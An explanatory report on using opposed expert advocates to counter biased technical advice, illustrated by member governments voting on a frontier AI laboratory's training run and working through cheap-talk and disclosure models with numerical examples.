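# Competing expert advocates as a remedy for biased technical advice to governments

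## The problem of biased advice and the proposal to set experts against each other

In competing expert advocacy, a decision-maker who cannot judge a technical question alone hears two or more experts, or teams of experts, argue for different answers, and then decides. Trial courts in the English-speaking world work roughly this way. Governments have tried it on foreign policy, intelligence estimates and energy research, mostly because the people who know most about a technical programme often run it and usually want it to continue. Since 2025, outside reviewers have done something similar with AI developers' risk reports, in which a developer makes its case about how dangerous its AI systems are and how well it contains the danger.

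### A vote on a training run

Several governments jointly own a frontier AI laboratory, one whose systems are about as capable as any in existence. Its staff want to continue a training run with ten times the computing power they have used so far. The member governments must vote to approve the whole increase, approve part of it and look again later, or refuse. The danger depends mostly on what the larger system will be able to do, which nobody can measure before it exists. Only the staff who designed the run are in a position to make a good guess, and they want to go ahead.

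Until very recently, such laboratories had only been proposed. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion, and private founders have committed €800 million over five years. The participating states also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so its members have not yet faced a vote like the one above.

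Other designs show what the vote might look like. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes two independent expert boards, one of them for scaling and deployment, and leaves ultimate control with the member countries. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Its members would include the United States, its closest intelligence allies and the countries on which the chip supply chain depends, but the non-US members would have real influence over only a small number of decisions. The model is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how member states voted while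 COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed the system for its first fifteen years. COMSAT also represented the United States in the voting, so the other members were dealing with a manager that had a stake in the outcome. A government that votes only occasionally has few chances to learn whose advice it can trust.

Training runs add a further difficulty, because the safety argument has to come before the best evidence. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a system in which a developer must submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe before starting it. Outside assessors comment on the argument, and the run does not go ahead if regulators remain unconvinced. But Belfield also points out that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released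 it.

### How honest experts can mislead

Economists who study this situation call the staff "senders" and the governments a "receiver". This report uses "advisers" and "decision-maker" instead. An *adviser* is someone who knows more than the decision-maker about the question and sends a report. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that chooses after hearing the advisers. An adviser's *bias* is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the decision-maker would want if fully informed.

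Advice can be biased under that definition without anyone lying. People look first for financial bias, which does exist. For example, one of the private founders of the new European laboratory is AMD, which makes the chips such laboratories run on. Career interests can also bias advice, without any payment, by keeping advisers silent. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons, only the US Army had really wanted them, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet according to an account that the political scientist Alexander George quotes in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the question had not reached a president earlier because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State was willing to accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change.

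Beliefs also bias advice. Two researchers can agree on every test result from the training run and still disagree about how the members should vote, because one of them expects a rival to build the same system within the year regardless of the vote.

Selection also biases advice, and it is probably the hardest source of bias to see from outside. Suppose a hundred qualified researchers each honestly estimate the chance that the run ends in serious harm. Their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, and the average, 20 percent, is correct. If everyone whose estimate is above 20 percent declines to work at the laboratory, the fifty who remain will average 10 percent, half the true figure. All fifty are sincere, so an oath of honesty would not change their answers. A minister who distrusts the first answer and asks the other forty-nine will become more confident without being better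 informed.

### What should change a vote

Advisers can send two sorts of message. A statement such as "We judge the run to be safe" is *cheap talk*, because it takes no effort to make and the members cannot check it. A test result that a member's own engineers can reproduce is *verifiable evidence*, which an adviser can show or withhold but cannot fake. An adviser can still mislead by withholding some of the evidence, as when a laboratory that ran twenty tests shows only the eighteen that went well.

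How the members should interpret a message depends on how they expect the staff to behave, and the staff's behaviour depends on what they expect the members to believe. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. If the staff want to proceed whatever the danger, simple trust is not an equilibrium, because the staff would always call the run safe and the members would do better to ignore them. In equilibrium, the staff always call the run safe and the members vote as if they had heard nothing. In a *full revelation* equilibrium, by contrast, the decision-maker learns everything the advisers know. Much of the formal theory is about when adding a second adviser with an opposite bias can produce full revelation.

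A *signal* is a message whose arrival, absence or content should change what the decision-maker believes. Its strength is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the message is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds of danger after the message = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the members initially believe there is a 10 percent chance that the run is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The staff recommend going ahead in 95 of 100 safe cases and 90 of 100 dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of their recommendation is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the members' estimate of the danger falls from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

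Whether that matters depends on how likely danger must be before the members would vote no. Let *p* be the probability of danger and *b* the benefit of a safe run, and suppose a dangerous run would do harm worth 3*b*. Approving the run is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than 3*pb*, which means *p* must be below 25 percent. If the staff approve, the probability is well below that threshold. If they disapprove, it is still below it. The staff disapprove in 10 of 100 dangerous cases and 5 of 100 safe ones (they sometimes ask for a delay for ordinary reasons), a ratio of 2, so their disapproval raises the probability of danger only to 18 percent. These members would therefore vote yes whatever the staff told them.

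This standard is demanding, and it is the right one for judging any arrangement that adds a second expert. More or better argument is worthwhile only if something the members might hear would change their decision.

### Three devices for getting an objection

Governments and companies use three main devices to put a contrary case in front of a decision-maker.

| Device | Who writes it | Does the writer believe the case? | Is objection compulsory? |
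|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing brief | Whoever a rule assigns to argue against the main recommendation | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Red team | A group appointed to attack a plan, system or assessment and report its weaknesses | It need not doubt the plan at the start, but it should believe what it reports | The attack is compulsory; finding a fault is not |
| Minority report | Experts who took part in an assessment and disagree with its conclusion | Yes | No |

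An opposing brief is written whether the run is safe or dangerous, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a minister who votes no because "there was a case against" has made a mistake. The brief's content can be evidence. Suppose the run has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the writer can find a reproducible test failure in 60 of 100 dangerous runs but only 10 of 100 safe ones. A brief that contains such a failure has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance of danger to 40 percent, which changes the vote. A brief without one lowers the chance to just under 5 percent. These figures assume that the writer has enough access to find the failure. Without that access, the brief can offer only argument.

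The existence of a minority report is informative because nobody had to write it. Suppose some of the staff dissent in 30 of 100 dangerous cases and 5 of 100 safe ones, again a ratio of 6. If dissent then becomes bad for careers, and nine in ten would-be dissenters keep quiet in either case, a dissent that does appear still has a ratio of 6. But the absence of dissent, which used to cut the odds of danger by about a quarter, now cuts them by less than 3 percent. Members who are reassured by a unanimous report will be relying on a consensus that carries almost no information because of the laboratory's promotion policy.

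A red team's great advantage over both kinds of document is that it can produce evidence nobody had before. Its weakness is that a failure to find problems is strong evidence only if the team was capable and had months and full access. The same result is close to worthless if the team had a week and a restricted version of the model. Members would have to know the team's ability, time and access to judge the result.

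### Multiple advocacy and the science court

The standard modern source for the idea that a government should organise its own disagreements is George (1972), *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. George started from the fact that departments fight over policy anyway, and asked how a president could turn the fighting into balanced analysis. He set three conditions: the executive must make sure that someone argues for each option worth considering, equalise or compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and catch breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. He identified nine types of breakdown from US decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation.

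George gave the job of custodian to the president's national security assistant. He argued that the custodian should not also advise on policy, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's personal power or carry out decisions already taken, because each of those tasks gives the custodian a stake in the outcome. In a joint laboratory, the director would be the natural person to organise the opposing case, but these restrictions rule the director out on nearly every count.

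The condition about resources is also harder to meet than it sounds. George wanted people with enough weight, competence and skill at persuasion to hold their own, so putting one person from each agency on a committee is not enough. A handful of officials from a small member state would need a good deal of help to face several hundred researchers. A balanced hearing also takes time. George warned that a crisis strains the arrangement just when such a hearing matters most, and staff can always tell the members that a competitor is about to overtake them.

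George considered appointing a critic a much weaker remedy. He cited the former official James Thomson on the "domestication" of devil's advocates during the Vietnam War, in which the doubter became a fixture whom colleagues heard out politely and then ignored. Sincere opponents could be treated more harshly. When Vice-President Humphrey tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, the White House shut him out of its inner councils for some months.

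Perhaps the most important caution comes from one of George's notes, about the 1954 debate among President Eisenhower's advisers over whether to intervene in Indochina. George judged the advocacy unusually vigorous and effective, but added that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. Debate can bring out what a participant already knows. If nobody knows what the larger model will do, two well-matched advocates will not find out by arguing, though a red team or a smaller trial run might reveal it.

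George acknowledged that his theory rested on a narrow range of cases. Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which he wrote with Eric Stern, concluded that practices of this kind had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for easy evaluation. George was assessing his own proposal, yet the verdict was only cautiously favourable.

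Arthur Kantrowitz, who headed the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed something narrower and more formal, a court that would consider only the facts. He complained that policymakers lack the expertise to weigh technical data and that politics distorts the facts, a view that Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* later described as close to a consensus. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended an experiment, as Physics Today's *Advisory group recommends test of science court* reported, and Kantrowitz chaired the task force that drafted the procedure.

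A body that needed the facts for a policy decision would sponsor and pay for the inquiry. Under the procedure set out in Physics Today, advocates for the conflicting scientific views would first agree on the wording of the question and choose the judges, who would be scientists but not experts in the disputed area. Advocates and judges would then go through each side's claims and strike out whatever was not in dispute. Witnesses would testify on the remaining claims, the advocates would cross-examine them, and the judges would report what they took the facts to be. Politicians would still decide policy. The choice of judges is the clever part, because the minister would get the facts from people who can follow a technical argument but have no programme of their own to protect.

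Scientists objected that facts and policy cannot be separated so neatly. The issue had already come up in the dispute over a US anti-ballistic missile system. George Rathjens, Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner led the scientific opposition to the system in 1969. When the Operations Research Society of America later issued a report on the dispute, the three replied that the debate had been political and not merely technical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). The physicist Barry Casper made a similar objection to the science court in 1976. People also disagreed about procedure, especially whether testimony should be oral or written. The choice matters because cross-examination can expose a weak claim but can also reward the better performer.

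The objection about values has merit, but it does not defeat the proposal. In the training run example, a court could report on *p*, the probability of danger. It should not report that a dangerous run is three times as bad as a safe one is good, and member governments may well disagree about that figure. Someone still has to decide which harms count as "danger" before the hearing opens, and the critics are right that this is a choice about values.

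The proposal has rarely been put into practice. Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* described two attempts. In spring 1977 the US Department of Energy used a similar adversary procedure to compare alternative designs for nuclear fusion. In Minnesota, a science court was proposed for a dispute over the siting of a power line, but the hearing never took place. Two cases prove little, but they fit the objection, because the procedure went ahead for one agency's technical comparison and not for a public dispute over where to build.

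### Where the evidence comes from

George and Kantrowitz argued mostly from experience and good sense. More rigorous evidence comes from several sources, each with its own limits. Formal models use assumptions about what advisers know and want to derive what a decision-maker can learn in equilibrium. A proof can show that a device must fail under given conditions, or which condition it requires, but not that ministers reason like the decision-makers in the model.

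Laboratory experiments test that last point. Volunteers play adviser and decision-maker for small sums. The experimenter knows the right answer and can therefore count how often conflicting advice helps and how often people respond to it by ignoring all of it, which is called the *confusion effect*. Other experiments compare appointed critics with sincere ones. In a newer group, AI systems argue opposite sides before a less knowledgeable judge. This setup comes closest to the gap in knowledge between a laboratory's staff and a minister, but the volunteers in these experiments don't risk their careers by speaking up.

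Legislatures, regulators and intelligence services have long records of organised dissent. In 1976, for example, a panel of outsiders called Team B challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. Such records show who was willing to object and whether anyone acted on the objection. They seldom show what would have happened without it, and it may take decades to learn who was right. Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports have the right subject and the right kind of expert, but they are few and recent. For now, it is easier to learn whether a review changed a developer's report than whether the reviewers were right about the danger.

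## Theory when advisers can say anything: one expert against two opposed experts

Economists usually study biased advice with models in which the decision maker chooses a number instead of voting. Suppose the members of the joint laboratory can approve any share of the proposed increase in computing power, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Let θ be the share they would choose if they knew everything the staff know. Before hearing any advice, they think every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If they choose *a*, their loss is (*a* − θ)², so an error of 0.2 produces four times the loss of an error of 0.1.

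The staff know θ and want θ + *b*, where *b* is their bias. If *b* is 0.1 and the right share is 0.5, the staff want 0.6, and their loss grows with the square of the chosen share's distance from 0.6. Only the size of the bias matters here, not whether it comes from career interests or sincere belief. Every report is cheap talk, so the staff can claim any value of θ.

### One adviser

Suppose the staff report θ exactly and the members believe them. When θ is 0.5, the staff would do better to report 0.6. If the members learn to subtract 0.1, the staff will add another 0.1, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot be an equilibrium, but vague ones can. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the adviser divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth.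 Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

With *b* = 0.1, the staff can manage only two intervals. Call the cutoff between them *c*. Members who hear "below *c*" choose the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2, and members who hear "above *c*" choose the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. When θ is exactly *c*, the staff must be indifferent between these two decisions, so the decision they want, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

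*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

The cutoff is therefore 0.3. The staff can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the members then choose 0.15 or 0.65. Within an interval of width *w* the average squared error is *w*²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability *w*, so the members' expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308. With no advice they would choose 0.5, and their expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833.

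The upper interval is wider because the staff are tempted to overstate, which makes a high report less credible. In general, each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. A third message becomes possible only if *b* is less than 1/12. At *b* = 0.2, the cutoff drops to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.0608. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the staff cannot convey any information to the members. An equilibrium in which the members ignore the staff also exists at every lower level of bias.

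The staff lose from this too. Their expected loss at *b* = 0.1 is 0.0408, but it would be only 0.01 if they could commit to telling the truth. The members could also do better by letting the staff decide. The staff would always choose 0.1 more than the members want, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of what the members lose when they take advice and decide themselves. Governments have good reasons not to hand over such a decision, but the loss from doing so is a useful benchmark for judging any second adviser.

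All of this assumes that the members know *b*. Suppose they think it is 0.1 but it is actually 0.2. The staff will then say "above" whenever θ is more than 0.2, and the members will still respond with 0.15 or 0.65. Their loss will be 0.0458, about 50% more than the 0.0308 they expected but still less than with no advice.

### A second adviser with the opposite bias

The two-expert model adds a critic who also knows θ but wants θ − *b*, and both advisers report at the same time. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel analysed this case in 1989 to explain why a legislature might want committee members with opposed interests to examine the same bill. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) sets out Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, and a later alternative to it, for the numerical case used here.

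In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the members follow the two advisers' reports when they match. If the reports conflict, the members treat them as uninformative and choose 0.5, as they would without advice. Either adviser can therefore force a decision of 0.5 by contradicting the other. If θ is 0.2, the staff want 0.3. Telling the truth gets them 0.2, which is 0.1 away, and disagreeing gets them 0.5, which is 0.2 away, so they tell the truth. But if θ is 0.4, the staff want exactly 0.5 and can get it by disagreeing. The critic can do the same when θ is 0.6.

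The same comparison for other values of θ shows that both advisers are truthful when θ is below 0.5 − 2*b* or above 0.5 + 2*b*. The range in between stays hidden. Its width is 4*b*, so the expected loss is

(4*b*)³/12 = 16*b*³/3

At *b* = 0.1 the hidden range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the loss is 0.0053, so adding the critic cuts the members' loss by more than four-fifths. This benefit shrinks quickly as the advisers become more extreme, because the loss grows with the cube of the bias. At *b* = 0.2 the hidden range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the critic reduces the loss only from 0.0608 to 0.0427, which is slightly worse than the 0.04 the members would lose by letting the staff decide alone. At *b* = 0.25 the hidden range covers every possible value.

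### Full revelation and the beliefs behind it

This equilibrium depends on how the members react to a disagreement, and they could have reacted differently. If both advisers always tell the truth, they never disagree. Bayes' rule determines how the members update only on things that sometimes happen, so the theorist can choose any belief for them to hold after a disagreement. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, used this freedom to construct an equilibrium in which the members learn θ exactly, whatever it is. In that equilibrium, the members react to each possible disagreement in a way that makes both advisers regret it.

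Suppose the staff report 0.6 and the critic reports 0.5. Either θ is 0.5 and the staff exaggerated, or θ is 0.6 and the critic understated it. If θ is 0.5, the staff would prefer any decision between 0.5 and 0.7 to a decision of 0.5. If θ is 0.6, the critic would prefer any decision between 0.4 and 0.6 to a decision of 0.6. To avoid rewarding a lie, the members must therefore choose 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, which rules out any compromise between the two reports.

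One rule that works at *b* = 0.1 is for the members to choose 1 whenever the staff report the higher number, unless the critic's report is above 0.8, in which case they choose 0. If the staff report the lower number, the members can choose the midpoint of the two reports. Neither adviser gains by lying under this rule. But the members would approve the whole increase if the staff reported 60 percent and the critic reported 50, and a minister would probably struggle to justify that decision to a parliament.

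Krehbiel (2001), in *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*, made much the same complaint, calling the signalling in Krishna and Morgan's key result "distinctly less plausible". He was defending his own earlier model, but the objection has a more exact form that does not rely on judgments of plausibility. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, supposed that each expert has a small chance of observing the wrong value without knowing it. Experts then sometimes disagree by accident, so members must use Bayes' rule to interpret disagreements. Members who hear 0.6 and 0.5 must conclude that one expert has probably made a mistake. If they cannot tell which, they will choose about 0.55, and staff who know that θ is 0.5 will prefer that outcome to the one they would get by telling the truth. Battaglini proved that when the decision concerns a single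 number, no equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully survives even a tiny chance of error. If both biases are large, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives it.

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) cites a result by Ambrus and Lu (2014) that experts who observe the truth imperfectly can still come arbitrarily close to revealing it if the range of possible truths is large enough. The members' range runs only from 0 to 1. Even with perfectly informed experts, Battaglini's exact condition for full revelation by opposed advisers is that their two biases add up to no more than half the range, which here means *b* of at most 0.25.

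The same advisers, with the same knowledge and biases, can leave the members with a loss of 0.0053 or no loss, depending on what everyone expects a disagreement to mean. Theory alone does not determine which expectation will prevail. In laboratory tests, Battaglini and colleagues found behaviour closer to Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium than to the fully revealing one.

### Who drafts the motion

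So far the members have been free to choose any share, which students of legislatures call an *open rule*. Under a *closed rule*, one adviser drafts a proposal, the other may comment but not propose anything, and the decision-maker can only accept the proposal or keep the status quo. Governments are under a closed rule when they vote yes or no on a motion drafted by the laboratory's staff.

Suppose the members have already approved a share of 0.5, which stands if the motion fails, and *b* is 0.1. If θ is 0.9, the staff propose 1. The critic would like 0.8 but prefers 1 to 0.5, so the critic supports the motion and the staff get their ideal share. If θ is 0.7, the critic wants 0.6 and would rather keep 0.5 than accept anything above 0.7. The staff therefore propose 0.7, which happens to be exactly right. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule equilibrium, the staff compromise to win the critic's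 support only when θ is between 0.6 and 0.8. When θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the decision stays at 0.5, and everywhere else the staff get their ideal share.

The staff's knowledge is put to better use under the closed rule, because they have more reason to use it when they control the proposal. The rule also shifts decisions toward what the staff want, by 0.06 on average at *b* = 0.1. The open rule is better for the members at that level of bias, but the closed rule is much better at *b* = 0.2, where the gain in information outweighs the shift.

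Krishna and Morgan reached the opposite ranking by selecting different equilibria. In their equilibria, the members accept the motion only if the two advisers' messages match exactly. The drafter can no longer tilt the average decision, and errors occur only when θ is within 2*b* of the status quo. Even so, the closed rule always loses some information, which the open rule can avoid.

| Arrangement | Members' expected loss, *b* = 0.1 | Members' expected loss, *b* = 0.2 |
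|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| One adviser, open rule | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| One adviser decides alone | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Two opposed advisers, open rule, disagreement treated as empty | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two opposed advisers, closed rule, staff tilt the decision | 0.0073 | 0.0187 |
| Two opposed advisers, closed rule, no tilt | 0.0013 | 0.0107 |
| Two opposed advisers, open rule, full revelation | 0 | 0 |

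Krishna and Morgan also showed that full revelation is possible under a *modified rule*, in which both advisers make proposals and the decision-maker chooses between them and the status quo. For a joint laboratory, this would mean letting the critic propose a rival motion. This is a small procedural change, but the result depends on the same generous assumptions about beliefs as before.

A board of experts might also stand between the staff and the members. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, studied a legislature that learns what a lobbyist knows only through a committee it appoints. If the lobbyist's bias is small, the legislature does best with a closed rule and a committee that shares the lobbyist's interests. If the bias is middling, it should keep the closed rule and choose a committee whose preferences lie between its own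 and the lobbyist's. An open rule and a committee biased against the lobbyist are best only when the bias is large. In this model, members who think their staff are nearly neutral would therefore have no reason to appoint a hostile board.

### Advisers who speak in turn

In practice, the writer of an opposing brief has usually read the recommendation it opposes, which changes the results. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) has the decision-maker consult two perfectly informed experts in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice before speaking. The decision-maker does not learn everything the experts know in any equilibrium of this model.

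When two experts are biased in the same direction, it matters whether they report simultaneously or in turn. Suppose both want 0.1 more than the members do. If they report simultaneously, the members can adopt the rule of believing the lower report. Neither expert can then raise the decision alone, and neither wants to lower it, so both tell the truth. The rule fails if the experts can talk beforehand, because they would agree to add 0.1 each and the members would see two matching reports. If the experts speak in turn, they can exaggerate without any prior agreement. When θ is 0.5, the first says 0.6, and the second, who also wants 0.6, repeats it. Krishna and Morgan proved that when experts speak in turn, consulting two with the same bias is never better than consulting one.

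Krishna and Morgan found that when two experts have opposite biases, consulting both is always better than consulting one. They also found that full revelation may become possible again if the decision-maker extends the debate to allow rebuttal, because the second expert must then consider how the first will answer. The staff's right of reply can therefore draw out more of what the experts know, as well as making the process fairer.

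Organisations usually seek a second opinion from reviewers in the same professional circle as the staff, who read the staff's report before writing their own. The result on like-minded experts means that, in this model, such reviewers may add nothing even if they know as much as the staff. The members could collect both reports before either side sees the other's, but as the example of the lower report shows, this protects them only if the two sides have not already agreed on what to say.

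### Decisions with more than one part

The members must decide more than one question about a training run, including how strong the safeguards should be. Battaglini (2002) proved that with two experts and more than one dimension, full revelation is possible however large the conflict of interest, except in special cases, one of which matters here.

Safeguards can be measured on a scale comparable with the one for computing power. The staff want 0.1 more computing power than the members do, and agree with them about safeguards. The critic wants 0.1 less computing power and 0.1 more safeguards than the members do. In Battaglini's construction, each adviser's answer can move the decision only at right angles to that adviser's bias. The members therefore ask the critic how much computing power to approve, and any change in the critic's answer changes the safeguards by the same amount. They ask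 the staff only how far above or below the level of computing power to set the safeguards.

If the critic now understates the computing power by *d*, the members also reduce the safeguards by *d*. The critic's loss becomes (0.1 − *d*)² + (0.1 + *d*)², or 0.02 + 2*d*², which is smallest when *d* is zero. The critic wants less computing power but still reports it truthfully, because understating it would also reduce the safeguards, which the critic doesn't want. The staff also tell the truth, because their answer affects only the safeguards, where they want what the members want. The members then combine the two answers.

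This equilibrium avoids most of the objections to full revelation in one dimension. When the two numbers have no upper or lower limit, every pair of answers describes a possible decision. The members therefore never receive incompatible answers, and the equilibrium holds even if the experts make small errors. Battaglini also showed that, with squared losses, two experts who meet beforehand cannot find another pair of strategies that both would stick to. The experts do not need to know each other's preferences fully.

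The members, however, must know the direction of each adviser's bias. If the critic wants only 0.05 more in safeguards, not 0.1 as the members believe, the critic's best lie is to understate computing power by 0.025, and the members end up with 0.025 too little of both. This error is small for a fairly large misjudgement, which makes the construction more attractive than its geometry suggests.

The construction fails when the two biases lie on the same line. If the staff want more computing power and the critic wants less, the members can trust both advisers about safeguards but neither about computing power, so the problem is again one-dimensional. A rule that requires someone to argue directly against the staff's recommendation will tend to create this kind of pair. Battaglini's result supports choosing a critic who cares about something else, such as security or the burden on the electricity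 grid.

Battaglini took his motivating example from the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. He quotes the political scientist David Austen-Smith's account, in which supporters of tighter rules presented extensive information on health and the environment and almost ignored the economy, while opponents argued almost entirely about costs such as unemployment in the car industry. Battaglini treats this as evidence that opposed interests can together convey a good deal of information. But if each side's bias lay wholly on its own issue, Congress would have relied, under his construction, on environmentalists about jobs and on carmakers about health. In the actual debate, each side talked about the issue on which it was least trustworthy and selected its data to fit its bias.

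### Limited budgets

Real decisions also have limits, such as a fixed budget. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a policymaker who must divide such a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini's method, the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. If one analyst lies, the two answers may add up to more than the budget. The policymaker must then decide what to believe after an impossible pair of reports, which brings back the problem of arbitrary beliefs.

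The members of the joint laboratory could face the same problem. If the critic recommends 0.9 of the computing power and the staff say safeguards should be 0.3 higher, the safeguard level would be 1.2 on a scale that stops at 1.

Ambrus and Takahashi found that much of the pessimism of the one-dimensional case returns when the range of possible decisions is limited. Full revelation is still possible if the biases are small compared with that range, but not if they are large and point in sufficiently different directions. For instance, if the possible decisions form a disc of radius 1 and the two biases point in different directions, full revelation requires that neither bias be longer than 1. Large biases in exactly opposite directions rule out full revelation in almost any bounded space.

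Some of the remaining fully revealing equilibria also depend on implausible beliefs. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore required that slight differences between the experts' observations change the decision only slightly, which most people would consider reasonable. In a bounded two-dimensional space with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction.

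Partial information is more robust than full revelation. Under mild conditions, if the two biases are not completely opposed, an equilibrium with this continuity property exists in which the amount of information stays above a fixed minimum, no matter how large the biases become. By contrast, a single adviser with a large enough bias can convey nothing in the one-dimensional model. A second adviser can therefore still be useful without full revelation, but this again depends on the two biases not being completely opposed.

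### What the advisers know

Most of these models assume that both advisers know θ perfectly. Nobody at the laboratory knows it that well, and the staff partly control what anyone can learn about it because they choose which tests to run.

Atakan and colleagues let two experts with identical preferences choose what to investigate before they report. The decision-maker can see which tests they chose but not the results. In the equilibrium they construct, both experts pick the same test and report its result truthfully. If their reports conflicted, the decision-maker would know that one had lied and would make a choice both dislike. But the experts pick the test that suits them. In one example, the decision-maker initially thinks a claim is 45 percent likely to be true, and the experts choose a test that moves this to either 30 or 60 percent. Truthful reporting would not be an equilibrium in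 that example if they ran a fully conclusive test.

The comparison works only because the experts have the same information. If their results are unrelated, the decision-maker cannot use one to catch a lie about the other. This makes it hard to choose what data a critic should have. A critic who sees the staff's own data can expose a false report of it but may know nothing new. Separate data may reveal something the staff missed, but then a difference between the two reports no longer proves that anyone lied. If the decision-maker can inspect the data directly, the advice is no longer cheap talk, and different models apply.

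### A yes-or-no vote

The fully revealing equilibria in one dimension also need a flexible decision, because the members deter lies by threatening to overshoot or undershoot. Governments that can only approve or refuse cannot make this threat. In the earlier example, the members would approve the run if the probability of danger, *p*, is below 25 percent. Suppose both advisers know *p*, and the staff would approve the run up to 40 percent but the critic only up to 15 percent.

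When *p* is below 15 percent, everyone wants a yes, and when it is above 40 percent, everyone wants a no. Between those figures, the staff want a yes and the critic wants a no, so they are in pure conflict over the chance of approval, and *p* does not affect what either can achieve by talking. By the minimax theorem, every equilibrium of such a game gives the same chance of approval. The vote therefore cannot depend on *p* within this range, which contains the members' own threshold. Different beliefs about disagreement cannot help, because there is no third outcome that both advisers dislike. Approving part of the increase would add a third outcome, but both advisers could probably accept it, so it would be a poor deterrent.

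The members can still benefit from advice. Suppose *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 50 percent, and a dangerous run is again three times as bad as a safe run is good. Approving the run without advice is then worth nothing on average. Following the staff is worth 16 percent of the benefit of a safe run, following the critic is worth 21 percent, and perfect information would be worth 25 percent. Hearing both advisers cannot raise the value above 21 percent, so the members might as well listen to the critic alone. The critic is more useful only because the critic's cutoff of 15 percent is closer to the members' 25 percent than the staff's 40 percent is. If the staff always want a yes and the critic always wants a no, they disagree at every value of *p*, and their unsupported opinions are worth nothing to the members, separately or together.

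The theory also assumes a single decision-maker, but a joint laboratory has several. A government that would refuse above 15 percent should regard this critic as unbiased, while one that would accept 40 percent could follow the staff. Each government should follow the adviser whose limit is closest to its own. To do that, it must know the advisers' limits, and an adviser who wants influence has an incentive to claim a moderate one.

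## Theory when advisers must find or disclose evidence

Advisers whose word can't be trusted may still have evidence that others can verify, such as a reproducible test result. The members then depend on someone to find the evidence and on the laboratory's staff to disclose it. A critic can help with both, but can also make the staff less willing to search or share.

### When silence gives the result away

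Suppose the staff have tested a smaller version of the system to estimate the chance that the full run is dangerous. The result is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent. The staff want the members to estimate this chance as low as possible, and they can either show the result or say nothing.

Members who hear nothing might first assume the average result, 25 percent. Staff with a result of 5 or 15 would then show it. Members would infer from silence that the result was 25, 35 or 45, which average 35, so staff with a result of 25 would show it too. That leaves 35 and 45, so staff with a result of 35 would also show it, and members would infer 45 from silence. Sceptical members therefore learn the result, whatever it is, from one biased adviser. Economists call this *unravelling*.

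Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the question and the parties' preferences. In the example, the members must know that the test exists, that the staff have the result, and which decision the staff favour.

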